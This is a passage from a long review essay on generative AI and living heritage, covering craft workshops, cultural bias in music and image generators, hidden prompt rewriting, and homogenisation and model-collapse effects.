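Han and colleagues also asked about attitudes before and after the visit. Willingness to take part in heritage work rose by about 0.2 points among those who sketched and 1.1 among those who generated pictures. The researchers tested each group's change separately and didn't compare the two directly, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks. Their follow-up a week later tested knowledge but not attitudes, so the extra enthusiasm may have faded by then.

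Of these projects, the study still gives the best support for one step of the argument, that making pictures with AI can help people understand heritage and may make them care more about it. But the visitors had no craft to take up afterwards. Somebody who wants to protect a tower can support its repair, whereas embroidery needs people who will spend years learning it.

People may also become interested in AI rather than the tradition. *Beyond Bias* (2026) describes workshops in which one participant made images and videos based on her own embroidery, and others tried to reproduce the style of the Lascaux cave paintings. The discussions often turned to bias in the training data, which is a worthwhile subject but mostly concerns AI. The embroiderer already practised her craft before the workshops, so they did not introduce her to it.

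### From interest to practice

The argument is weakest on whether interested people become practitioners, which none of these projects tested. Han and colleagues followed up after a week, and the researchers on the Malian and lacquerware projects surveyed people as their workshops ended.

Unlike the lacquerware and Malian surveys, one dance study measured whether students' skill improved. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Traditional Art Forms* (Marella, Erukude and Veluru, 2025) describes DancingInside, a program that compares a student's movements with a professional's and suggests corrections. It reports that students who trained with the program for two weeks improved about as much as they would have with a teacher in the room. The paper is a broad survey that reports this result second-hand, and the program gives feedback on movement instead of generating new dances.

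A study of the missing step, whether using a generator helps beginners learn a tradition and keep practising it, would not be hard to design. A workshop could randomly assign half of sixty beginners to use a generator for their designs, while the others copied old pieces and drew their own. A year later, the researchers would count how many people in each group still practised. A master who didn't know who had used the generator could also judge a piece each person had designed and made without it.

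A Colombian programme described in *GIMMICK* (2025), a test of how much AI models know about the world's cultures, deals with recruitment more directly. Masters recognised by their communities teach apprentices aged 14 to 35 by having them do the work, and the programme combines training with employment. The description covers aims, not results, so it doesn't show that this works better. But the programme offers apprentices a teacher and some prospect of an income, and an image generator offers neither. A generator could attract people to a tradition, and a programme like this could then train them.

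### Who will learn to design?

Artisans who already have the skills use generative tools differently, since they need ideas and time more than an introduction to the craft. *Modern Tools, Ancient Skills* (Cardini and Noguera, 2024) describes an early project in Guatemala, run in 2022 and 2023, in which artisans learned to use the general-purpose image generators DALL-E and Midjourney and turned the resulting ideas into bronze door knockers. The tools sped up design and suggested new directions, but the project also raised concerns about over-reliance. Image models have improved greatly since then, but artisans still have to choose an image and work out how to make it in metal.

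For *Preliminary Explorations of Generative AI and the Embodied Embroidery* (2026), Bryan-Kinns, Zhang and colleagues worked with eight Huayao embroiderers for six months, using models fine-tuned on 152 images of the embroiderers' own tradition. In the last eight days, the embroiderers and researchers designed small pieces together, and the embroiderers stitched them. Stitching the designs is a better test than asking people to rate pictures, because a design can look right on a screen and still be awkward to stitch. The preliminary analysis suggests that the models can support new work within the community's norms, but that the results still depend on the embroiderers' creativity and corrections by hand.

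The skilled women whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed mostly welcomed such designs. One said they saved her a lot of thinking time. Another admired a pair of dragons but found their bodies too fat and the edges too empty, which she said she would fix while stitching. An artisan in the lacquerware workshop liked being able to revise a pattern on screen, because mistakes are hard to correct on lacquer. These are impressions rather than measured times, but the artisans know the work well and there is little reason to doubt them.

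Some artisans were also uneasy. One in the *LacAIDes* workshop said that artisans put a great deal of themselves into pattern design, and wondered whether the software would replace them in that work. Another found that some generated patterns still fell short of the real culture, even after fine-tuning. A third, though, hoped the software would preserve old patterns for future makers. A searchable archive of the 946 originals would do that better, because it would keep each pattern unchanged instead of blending them as a model does.

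How serious the risk is depends partly on whether designing and making are separate jobs. Mad'in Europe's *When Digital Design Meets Hand Carving* describes a project in which digital models helped woodcarvers agree on a design before they started, though the carvers still used their own judgement to decide some of the surface and fine detail as they worked. If other crafts are similar, makers will keep part of the skill of design even when a machine produces the first sketch.

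Beginners might still miss learning to design a pattern before they cut or stitch it. According to Yuan and colleagues, Huayao beginners learn by imitation. Repetition teaches them the movements and a sense of composition, and eventually they can invent their own patterns. The woman who noticed the fat dragons had been stitching for more than twenty years. A beginner who always starts from a finished design will practise the stitches, but she may never have to decide how to fill an empty edge, and she may not notice when a model has filled one badly.

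Yuan and colleagues also see a more hopeful possibility they call "express first, learn later", in which a young person makes an appealing design with a model and then wants to learn how to stitch it. Generated patterns could also give beginners something to imitate, much as old skirts do now.

Their study can't show which outcome is more likely, because it included hardly any beginners. Only two of the 18 women had less than twenty years' experience. The researchers associate novices with a more hesitant attitude and a greater risk of dependence, but their own table lists the woman they quote as an example as having practised for over twenty years.

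Asking experienced artisans would not settle whether image generators help beginners learn to design. Experienced artisans learned before these tools existed, so they can reject a bad pattern and work without the software. People who use it from their first lesson may not be able to do either. The time saved is obvious immediately, but a loss of design skill might not show until today's beginners have to teach.

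Huayao embroidery has recovered from a change of this kind before. In the 1970s a simpler version, influenced by line drawings by the Han, China's majority people, became popular and changed many of the filler motifs. By the 1990s the embroiderers had returned to the earlier forms. Families had buried many of the old pieces with the dead, so this recovery presumably depended a lot on women who still remembered how to make them. A workshop that wants to use a generator without losing that knowledge could have apprentices design their own patterns by hand before they use the software.

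## How accurately do models render traditional music and images?

A beginner who imitates a generated pattern also learns its mistakes. Most people who ask a model for a folk song or a picture of a wedding could not spot them. Researchers have tried to measure how common these errors are by using software to compare generated work with real examples and by asking people who know the culture.

### Pitches that a format cannot store

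Some errors are already in the training data. Musicians measure small differences of pitch in cents, with 100 cents between neighbouring piano keys and 1,200 in an octave. Turkish music theory divides the octave into 53 steps of about 22.6 cents each, and a makam, a Turkish melodic mode, draws its notes from these steps. Steps 16 to 19 lie about 362, 385, 408 and 430 cents above the bottom note. The nearest note on a twelve-note scale is 400 cents for all four, so software that rounds to that scale stores them as the same pitch. Training cannot restore the differences, because the data no longer contains them.

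Some music models round pitch in this way. *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (Thickstun, Hall and colleagues, 2023) describes one that writes accompaniments to a melody. It stores every note as a start time, a length, an instrument and one of 128 pitches on the twelve-note Western scale. This format suits a lot of music, and listeners found the model's accompaniments about as musical as human ones over 20-second clips. But the format can't represent a pitch between two piano keys. Each note also keeps a single pitch throughout, so the format has to break a meend, the glide from one note to another in the Hindustani classical music of northern India, into separate notes.

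Symbolic models work with notes instead of sound. Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024), in *Missing Melodies*, found that about 51 percent of the music-generation papers they surveyed took this approach.

Audio generators such as Suno learn from recorded sound, which can hold any pitch, but they can still drift towards the pitches most common in those recordings. Mehta and colleagues warn that Suno may round the in-between notes of Middle Eastern maqam music to the nearest Western ones, and that a generated raga, an Indian melodic framework, may sound like a pop tune played on a sitar. They offer these as illustrations and do not report how often either happens.

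Representing pitch in fine detail doesn't guarantee better music. *Hierarchical Generative Modeling of Melodic Vocal Contours in Hindustani Classical Music* (2024) describes a singing model that generates the melody's exact pitch curve, including the movement between notes. Fifteen listeners trained in Hindustani music or its southern counterpart, Carnatic music, did not significantly prefer it to a similar model that worked from compressed audio. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement.

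### What is in the training data?

*Missing Melodies* also examined the music that researchers use to train models. A keyword search, limited to papers from eleven conferences and organisations, found 152 that introduced a dataset. These datasets hold more than a million hours of music in total. Pop makes up 20.7 percent of the hours, rock 17 percent and classical 13.5 percent. Folk music makes up 2.1 percent, or about 23,000 hours.

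The regional differences are much larger. Mehta and colleagues counted 6,128 hours of European music, 589 of South Asian, 570 of Middle Eastern and 27.5 of African music. By the paper's population figures, that is about eight hours of recordings per million Europeans and about 80 seconds per million Africans. They think Europe is so well represented partly because its old classical music is often free of copyright. None of the 244 papers on music generation they examined had a first author based in Africa.

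These regional figures cover about 11,500 hours of music, roughly one percent of the total, because few datasets record where their music comes from. The survey left out another 5,772 hours with no clear genre or region. Its headline finding, that about 86 percent of the hours come from the "Global North", therefore applies only to the labelled music. The survey's definition of the North includes East Asia.

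Region is also only a rough indicator of tradition, since Lagos pop counts as African music and a Sami chant recorded in Norway counts as European. The survey covers datasets that researchers have published, but the companies behind Suno and similar services also train on other data, which outsiders can't easily check.

Mehta and colleagues treat it as nearly self-evident that a model performs in proportion to the amount of music it has trained on. This is a reasonable rough expectation, but it needs testing because a model can apply some of what it learns from one kind of music to another. The best test is to compare the commercial systems' output with real recordings.

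### Comparing generated songs with real ones

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using GlobalDISCO, a collection of about 73,000 generated tracks and 93,000 real ones, covering artists from 79 countries and lyrics in 147 languages. The generated tracks come from four commercial systems: Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion.

The researchers collected the countries, genres and biographies of real artists from Wikipedia and the music database MusicBrainz. A language model turned each profile into a short description of the artist's style and wrote new lyrics. For one Turkish band, the description listed Turkish folk, Sufi and arabesque music, Anatolian rock and satirical lyrics. All four systems then generated songs from the same kind of description, and the researchers compared the results with the artists' most viewed tracks.

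Software can't compare two songs directly in any useful way, so the researchers first used other neural networks to turn each track into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Tracks that sound alike should get similar lists. The Fréchet audio distance then compares the whole set of real tracks with the whole set of generated ones:

FAD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average embeddings of the two sets. C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, tables showing how much the numbers in the embeddings vary and which of them vary together. tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower result means the sets are more alike, and the result is zero when their averages and covariances are identical.

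With a single number per track, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the number measures how much a singer slides between notes. Real recordings average 6 with a spread of 3, and generated ones average 5 with a spread of 1. The distance is (6 − 5)² + (3 − 1)² = 5. Most of it comes from the second term, because the generated singers all slide by about the same amount. The distance increases when generated tracks get the typical sound wrong and when they lack variety, but the score alone doesn't show which problem caused the increase.

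Solak and colleagues also used a newer measure, the kernel audio distance, which compares tracks pair by pair and doesn't assume that the embeddings follow a bell curve. Lower is again better. These are the kernel distances for eight of the thirteen regions, according to one of the three embedding models:

| Region | Suno | Udio | Mureka | Riffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 6.6 | 5.8 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
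| Western Europe | 7.4 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| Latin America | 7.8 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| Western Asia | 10.3 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| Eastern Asia | 11.3 | 7.9 | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| Northern Africa | 12.0 | 9.1 | 14.7 | 6.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 12.4 | 9.6 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Southern Asia | 14.9 | 7.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |

All four systems came much closer to real North American music than to music from Africa or most of Asia. The size of the gap varies, and Udio did far better than Suno on South Asian music. The ranking of the systems is less certain because it changes with the embedding model. Riffusion beats Udio for North America in the table, but with a second embedding model Udio is ahead, scoring 2.6 to Riffusion's 10.8 (lower is better).

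Some of the gap may come from recording quality rather than musical style. Generated songs have a clean studio sound, so old or rough recordings would measure as far from them even if a system got the music right. Small samples are unlikely to explain the regional pattern. The number of generated tracks ranges from 75 for one country to 2,861 for another, and the Fréchet distance tends to come out too high for small sets, but the kernel distance largely avoids this problem and shows the same pattern.

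The results for genres are more relevant to heritage. K-pop and southern hip hop, which have large audiences and plenty of recordings online, scored about as well as mainstream pop. Soukous, a dance music from Central Africa, scored badly. Australian pub rock did too, which suggests that the systems can also do poorly on a rich country's music if it is local enough. They also had trouble with opera and classical music.

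Solak and colleagues then examined what the generated songs resembled in the six regional genres with the worst scores. In five of the six, Mureka's songs were closer to real pop and rock than to real examples of the genre. Suno's versions of opera and of ghazal, a form of sung poetry from the Middle East and South Asia, were closer to real pop than to opera or ghazal. This distortion is serious because the user receives the songs under the traditional genre's label. Human listeners agreed with the measurements on a set of published examples, but the researchers had picked these examples because they showed the effect.

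The test used short, general descriptions, and better prompts might have produced better songs. More specific prompts helped at the workshop in Mali, but most users can't write them for a tradition they don't know. The four systems are versions from 2025, so their scores may not apply to newer ones.

### Do the measuring models share the bias?

An embedding model is a neural network with its own training data. Mehta and colleagues checked the training data of two models that researchers often use for the Fréchet distance, VGGish and PANN-CNN14. Guitar, piano or drums appear in 52 percent of the training clips for the first and 68 percent for the second. Sitar, tabla, accordion and bagpipes combined appear in less than 3 percent. GlobalDISCO used three kinds of embeddings, including PANN.

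*Universal Music Representations?* (2025) tested how well large audio models label recordings from six collections. The models did best on the two Western collections, less well on Greek and Turkish music, and usually worst on Hindustani and Carnatic music. Further training on each collection improved most models by only one or two percentage points. Such models could be used to judge generated music, but these results suggest they would be least reliable on ragas.

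A weak embedding model could make a score too high or too low. If it can't distinguish two ragas, it gives a performance in the wrong one nearly the same numbers as a performance in the right one. It might also be sensitive to something irrelevant, such as tape hiss, and make a good imitation look bad. The first problem seems more important here, because a poorly trained model is likely to miss the subtle features of a tradition. A low distance is therefore weak evidence that a generated raga is correct. The finding that a ghazal resembles pop is harder to dismiss, since even a crude measure can distinguish those two.

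Checking some properties doesn't require an embedding model. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) tests language models that write songs in the styles of the Bengali poets Rabindranath Tagore and Kazi Nazrul Islam, using a notation made of ordinary letters. A program checks whether the score is valid and stays in the requested scale. Three people who know both repertoires and have formal training in music theory judge the style of 180 of the songs. This division of work is sensible because a computer can reliably count wrong notes, but a song without any may still not sound like Tagore.

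### What image models get wrong

Image models have a similar problem with defaults. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five families of open image models on China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The prompts covered 36 subjects, including houses, dances and staple foods, and specified a traditional version, a modern version or neither. Some prompts did not name a country.

When a prompt named no country, the pictures looked American and modern. The researchers sorted the images into clusters and compared how each country's pictures were distributed across them, with a score of 1 meaning identical distributions. Pictures with no country named scored 0.89 against American ones. The score was almost the same for China and Korea, and 0.86 for Kenya and Nigeria. High scores alone don't prove an error, since neighbouring countries share some customs, but the models also made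 clear mistakes. They mixed Chinese and Japanese styles, gave Koreans the wrong dress and set Nigerian scenes on safari.

The researchers then tried to correct such pictures by telling each model to edit an image so that it represented, for example, traditional clothing in Nigeria. They repeated the instruction five times. Seventeen people, each rating only images of their own country, scored the results for image quality and cultural representation. Over the five rounds, an automatic score for how well a picture matches its prompt rose by an average of 0.7 percent, while most of the human scores fell steeply. A museum that relied on the automatic score would conclude that its pictures were improving.

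But culture explains only part of the drop in human scores. Averaged over the five models, scores fell by about 55 percent for Nigeria, 54 percent for the United States, 20 percent for India and 17 percent for Kenya. If a shortage of training examples were the main cause, American pictures should have lost the least. The human score averages quality and culture, so much of the fall is probably because repeated editing degrades pictures in general. Stable Diffusion 3.5 lost only about 3 percent, but it also changed the pictures least.

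Two other tests distinguished the faults more clearly. In one, the models started with a plain green mannequin and added a background, text in the local script, food, clothing and accessories. The text was often gibberish, and the pictures with accessories got the lowest quality scores. In the other, researchers asked models to restyle a whole picture, for example in "Nigerian style". One model often changed the colours or added national symbols but left the clothes and buildings almost unchanged. Pictures for countries other than the United States also tended to turn into paintings, while American ones stayed photographic.

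### Factual errors, stereotypes and disagreement

In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) had small groups from Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda judge pictures of their own countries. Google's Gemini generated the 312 images, which showed subjects such as a person, a breakfast or a birthday party. The groups wrote down what they expected to see before looking at the pictures, then scored each one and discussed the results. Most of these scenes aren't traditional art, but they include clothing, food, houses and celebrations, which are a large part of living heritage.

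Some of the faults were factual. Gemini showed a Swiss person in Bavarian lederhosen, which are German. A Kazakh outfit combined Kazakh, Uzbek and Russian elements, and a Mexican town had Spanish colonial buildings that don't belong there. Participants in an earlier workshop for the same project gave the example of canjeero, a Somali flatbread that a model might confuse with chapati or Ethiopian injera. People who know the place can correct such mistakes by pointing out the incorrect detail.

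Stereotypes are different because every detail in them can be true. Irish people do drink Guinness and wear green on St Patrick's Day, but Gemini put pints into family pictures, and leprechaun hats, flags and shamrocks into birthday parties. One such picture might be fair, and the fault appears only when the same few objects recur across many scenes. Mexican evaluators recognised Day of the Dead decorations and blamed the Pixar film *Coco* for spreading them to the rest of the year. Evaluators from Pakistan felt that Gemini had made the shalwar kameez, which people wear every day, look like a stage costume.

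Images can also be both inaccurate and stereotyped, as when Gemini showed Ugandans in poor, rural surroundings even though the prompt named Kampala, the capital. Overall, the groups found stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the images and considered about half of those demeaning.

The models were of little use to some communities. A Rohingya participant in the workshops had tried almost every AI platform and could not get a picture that looked Rohingya, even with an exact description. Other participants suggested that when a model lacks information, it should return a notice saying so instead of a picture. *Missing Melodies* recommends the same for genres missing from a music model's training data. Withholding the picture would prevent false images from spreading, but the software would still not depict the community.

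The evaluators did not always agree. Two French-speaking Swiss gave the picture with the lederhosen 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only German-speaking Swiss in the group gave it 1. The German speaker knew more and was right, so a majority vote would have approved a factual error.

Disagreements about whether a picture was demeaning have no such answer. In the Nigerian group, two men were satisfied with a portrait that the only woman, also the only member still living in Nigeria, found demeaning. The youngest Korean evaluator objected to a face with double eyelids because it reinforced a harmful beauty standard, but two evaluators aged 57 did not object. Irish people living abroad minded the Guinness more than those in Ireland, because it reminded them of small insults they had received.

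The Swiss and Ugandan groups both linked the pictures to tourism but reached opposite conclusions. The Swiss group found a stereotype in every picture but judged none demeaning, because the pictures showed the idealised Switzerland that the country promotes to tourists. The Ugandan group judged 60 percent of its pictures demeaning, and one member feared that such pictures would put tourists off.

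Kiden and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The Pakistani group averaged 0.53, the Korean group 0.01 and the Nigerian group slightly below zero. The Pakistani evaluators were all women of similar age, and the researchers suspect that similar people agree more. With only a few people per group, the percentages can't represent whole countries, but they do show that whether "the community" finds a picture acceptable can depend on who is asked. A heritage project should therefore record who objected and why instead of reporting an average.

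### Prompts rewritten out of sight

Stereotyped pictures can come from software that rewrites the user's prompt, as well as from training images. Many commercial systems use a language model to expand the prompt before the image model receives it. Users usually can't turn this off, and the ordinary web pages don't show them the expanded prompt.

For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected these hidden prompts from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted each one without naming a country and in 31 combinations of language and place.

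Prompts that named the United States were the most similar to prompts that named no country. For other places, the language model often added the same few words regardless of the subject. Egyptian prompts gained pyramids and sphinxes, and Mexican ones gained sombreros, mariachi bands and cactuses. Rich European countries were stereotyped too. Swiss prompts gained Alps, chalets, chocolate and fondue, and Finnish ones gained snow and birch trees, even for pictures about politics or advertising. In the Swiss and Nordic cases, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of prompts.

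Urman and colleagues tested whether the added words change the pictures, using two image models that don't rewrite prompts. They gave each model both the original and the rewritten prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos and the outback distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones distinctive of the British ones. The image model was the same in both cases, so the rewriting must have caused the difference.

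India was a partial exception because the image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts. Rewriting the prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Training data therefore matters too, as it presumably does for the open models in *Exposing Blindspots*. The experiment used only English prompts, apart from a smaller check on Switzerland, so rewriting may have a larger or smaller effect in other languages. The researchers used a vision model to describe the pictures, and it could have missed some details, but they found no invented stereotypes in the 150 descriptions they checked by hand.

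This part of the problem should be fairly easy to fix, because a developer can change the instructions for rewriting prompts without training a new image model. Systems could also show users the rewritten prompt, so that someone who asks for a Swiss kitchen can remove an added mention of the Alps.

### Does fine-tuning help?

A model that knows too little about a tradition can be trained further on good examples. Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Remembering to Shaping* with Haipai, the mixture of Chinese and Western styles that developed in Shanghai after the city opened to foreign trade in 1843. They asked nine pairs of people who had lived in the city to build a Shanghai street in virtual reality. An image model drew each building from a spoken request, and a second model turned the drawing into a 3D object.

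The standard image model often produced generic Chinese imagery. One participant asked for a building that combined Chinese and Western styles, with a warm street lamp. The result had lanterns, exaggerated upturned brackets under the roof and far too much red. The participant compared it to a building from the underworld. Another pair of participants complained that their building didn't look like Shanghai.

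The researchers had also fine-tuned the model on 312 images of Haipai architecture, and participants could switch to this version at any time. The disappointed pair switched, asked only for a red restaurant, and were happy with the result, a two-storey building in an old Shanghai style. Fine-tuning seems to have supplied details that the users would otherwise have had to describe.

The study doesn't show how much more accurate the fine-tuned version was. Participants chose when to use it, nobody compared the two versions on the same set of requests, and the judges were residents, not architectural historians. Only two of the 18 were originally from Shanghai. Fine details such as brickwork stayed blurred. The second model had to infer the backs of buildings from a picture of the front, and for one flower shop it produced only the front.

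Music has been tested more systematically. In *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025) fine-tuned two open audio models, MusicGen and Mustango, on Hindustani music and Turkish makam. They trained on 209 hours of Hindustani recordings and 157 hours of makam, cut into clips of up to 30 seconds. The clips' descriptions named the raga or makam, the rhythmic cycle and the instruments, which made them far more precise than a typical prompt from MusicGen's original training, such as one for an eighties pop track with drums and synthesiser.

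The researchers left the original parameters unchanged and added small trainable blocks, called adapters, that were 0.1 to 5 percent of the model's size. Adapters placed in the middle layers of MusicGen often reduced the output to beeps and static, perhaps because those layers encode basic knowledge of rhythm and tone colour that a few hundred hours of music can't rebuild. Adapters in the last layers added ornaments and fine pitch detail without destroying the rest. Adapters with about 40 million parameters generally worked best. Smaller ones couldn't capture enough, and larger ones sometimes made the results worse.

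Two listeners, one of them a music expert, then compared clips from five fine-tuned versions in a knockout contest with ten prompts. A version of MusicGen won for each tradition. The winner for Hindustani music used adapters that are good at short patterns such as ornaments, and the winner for makam used adapters that follow longer stretches of melody. Each took only 20 to 22 hours on a graphics processor, which a university department could afford.

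Even the better versions had faults. MusicGen repeated itself and used a narrow range of instruments, rhythms and melodies. Mustango was more varied and followed the Hindustani prompts more closely, but its notes were often out of tune or out of time with each other. The researchers suspect this is because Mustango's original training relied on chord and beat information that the new recordings didn't include. Its reliance on chords also makes it a poor starting point for music built on a single melodic line.

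Listeners also disagreed with the automatic score, preferring MusicGen for Hindustani music even though the best Mustango version had a lower (better) Fréchet distance, 6.4 against 10.0. Probably Mustango's wider variety brought its spread closer to that of the real recordings, and the score gave too little weight to its wrong notes. The researchers calculated the score with PANN-CNN14, one of the embedding models trained on few sitar and tabla recordings.

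None of this shows how accurate the fine-tuned music is. The contest didn't include the original models, so it can't show how much fine-tuning improved them. The listeners judged whether a clip was clear, pleasant and free of glitches, but a clip in the wrong raga can be all three. In a stricter test, several trained musicians would name the raga or makam of each clip without seeing the prompt. Thirty-second clips might still be too short, because a slow Hindustani performance establishes its raga gradually.

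Hindustani music and makam are also favourable cases, since researchers had already assembled large, carefully labelled archives of both. The Hindustani collection covers 200 ragas, with about an hour of training music for each on average. Many traditions have nothing comparable. All the African music that Mehta and colleagues could identify by region in their survey is less than a fifth the size of the set of recordings used to fine-tune the makam models.

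## Does widespread use of generative AI make traditions more alike?

A model that got every raga right could still make music less varied if enough people relied on it. This could happen in three ways. Models favour common patterns, so their output varies less than the work they were trained on. People who use a model accept some of its suggestions, which makes their work more like those patterns. And developers train later models partly on what earlier models produced, so rare variants can disappear from the training data.

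Researchers have demonstrated all three effects in laboratories, but mostly with writing and everyday pictures, not traditional arts.

### What models draw when nobody steers them

Solak and colleagues found that regional genres drifted towards pop after a single request to each system. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) let models act on their own output a hundred times in a row in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*.

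The image generator Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a sentence. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and Stable Diffusion XL generated a new picture from that description. Neither model was trained further during the runs. The researchers chose 100 opening sentences that differed as much as possible and ran each one at seven temperature settings, for a total of 700 runs.

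The pictures soon stopped showing their original subjects. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy papers, moved to people reading in a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Raising the temperature made successive pictures differ more, but the runs still ended with the same kinds of subject. Other combinations of image generators and image-describing models also ended in generic pictures.

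The drift is much better established than the count of 12 groups, which is only a rough description. The sorting program divides any collection into groups, and a rule of thumb decides how many. That rule mostly gave 15 to 20 groups for single temperatures but 12 for all 700 runs together, even though the whole collection can't contain fewer kinds of picture than one part of it. Some groups are also very broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light.

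Most of the detail is probably lost when the picture is described. If a picture shows a skirt with a filler motif from one valley, a 50-word description might mention only an embroidered skirt with geometric patterns. The generator would then draw the most common kind of skirt in its training data. The motif would be gone after one round and would return only by chance. The experiment's results fit this explanation. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, and the choice of image generator for only 0.2 percent. The instruction to use "vivid, artistic terms" may also have encouraged the storms.

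The loops had no people in them, and very few artists work that way. A painter would soon notice that the prime minister was missing from the pictures. But chains of people also drift. In what psychologists call iterated learning, each person learns from the previous person's version and passes on their own. In the experiments that Hintze and colleagues review, stories grew more conventional as they passed from one teller to the next. When people learned a mathematical curve from examples, the chain often ended with a straight rising line, whatever curve it had started with. Learners fill gaps with what they expect, so after enough steps the result reflects their expectations more than the original.

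Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026), in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, object to this comparison with people. They argue that a model's expectations come from online image collections that heavily over-represent rich Western countries, so its drift isn't just a normal part of passing things on.

A shared AI model could be worse for heritage than ordinary retelling. Singers in two villages have different expectations, so their versions of a song can drift apart, which is one way local styles arise. If both villages take their versions from the same model, both versions will drift towards what that model typically produces.

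Involving a person helps only if the model can draw what that person wants. In an earlier project, Safir and his co-workers tried to reproduce the Bangladeshi artist SM Sultan's paintings of rural life with DALL-E 3. Even with long, detailed prompts, the pictures misrepresented ordinary objects such as the boti, a curved kitchen blade, and the gamcha, a cotton towel. Their account gives no error rate, and newer generators may do better. Still, it describes users who knew exactly what was wrong and couldn't get the model to fix it.

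### What happens when people accept suggestions

The best evidence that AI suggestions make people's work more alike comes from a writing experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025). The participants were 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

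The researchers gave 65 of the writers suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Up to ten words appeared in grey after whatever the writer had typed, and the writer could accept them with one key or keep typing. The other 53 wrote without help. The researchers had not told the model to favour American culture, but it always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. It offered Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something that pointed to India.

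The researchers turned each text into an embedding and compared Indian and American texts on the same topic. Average similarity, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them.

The emails changed most. They mention no food or festivals, so the program had to rely on subtler habits of expression, and its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent with suggestions. That is only slightly better than always answering "India", which would have been right 55 percent of the time because 36 of the 65 people who had suggestions were Indian.

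AI suggestions moved the Indian writers' texts toward unaided American writing about twice as much as they moved the Americans' texts toward unaided Indian writing. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the shift, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

The essays written with AI suggestions were accurate but left out most of the local detail. One participant who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned sweets, gifts and a time of happiness and warmth. An unaided essay on biryani described the Malabar style, with nutmeg in the recipe and date chutney on the side, while an assisted one praised rich flavours and spices.

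There is less evidence that suggestions changed people's preferences. Sushi was the favourite food in three of the assisted Indian essays and none of the unaided ones, but with so few people, that difference could be due to chance. Christmas was about equally popular in both groups.

The experiment also can't show that anyone's own style changed. About half of the text in the assisted Indian essays came from the model, so those essays would have become more alike even if the writers' habits stayed the same. Each person wrote either with suggestions or without them, and nobody checked how the assisted writers wrote afterwards. The researchers' significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent evidence, although the pairs all come from the same 118 people, so the results are less certain than the tests imply.

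These writers also had little reason to reject a suggestion, since they earned two dollars for four texts of at least 50 words each. A Huayao embroiderer about to spend a year stitching a design has far more reason to reject a bad one, and the embroiderers in the previous studies corrected the patterns they were given. Suggestions are more likely to have this effect on captions, school projects, song lyrics and souvenirs, where speed matters more.

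People may not notice the loss of variety, because it doesn't show in any single piece of work. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reviews a growing number of experiments in which AI helped individuals on creative tasks while the results became more alike across people. It treats these as two outcomes that researchers have to measure separately. If a model suggests a lotus to fifty paper-cutters, each of them may make a better paper-cut than before, but a market that used to sell fifty different designs will now sell many paper-cuts of lotuses.

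### When models learn from earlier models

Once generated pictures and texts are online, developers may collect them as training data. Training models on the output of earlier models leads to a loss of rare content called model collapse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) explains this loss with ideas from the study of how skills survive or disappear in human populations.

Le considers a series of models, each trained on a mixture of its predecessor's output and fresh data, meaning new material made by people. Take one ornament that some fiddlers use. The next model can learn it in two ways. Either the fresh data include it, or the previous model knew it, copied it into its output, and the ornament is still current. If this happens again and again, the share of such ornaments that the models know settles at

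q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

- q* is the share of variants that the models still hold in the long run.
- φ (phi) is the probability that the fresh data for a new model contain a given variant.
- σ (sigma) is the probability that copying from the previous model preserves it.
- u is the probability that the variant goes out of date between one model and the next.

Suppose fiddlers in a region use 200 rare ornaments. Copying preserves each one 90 percent of the time, so σ = 0.9, and none goes out of date, so u = 0. If φ = 0.1, then q* = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 53 percent, and the models keep about 105 of the ornaments. If φ = 0.02, they keep about 17 percent, or 34. If φ = 0, they eventually keep none. Each new model would lose a tenth of the remaining ornaments, so about 70 would be left after ten models.

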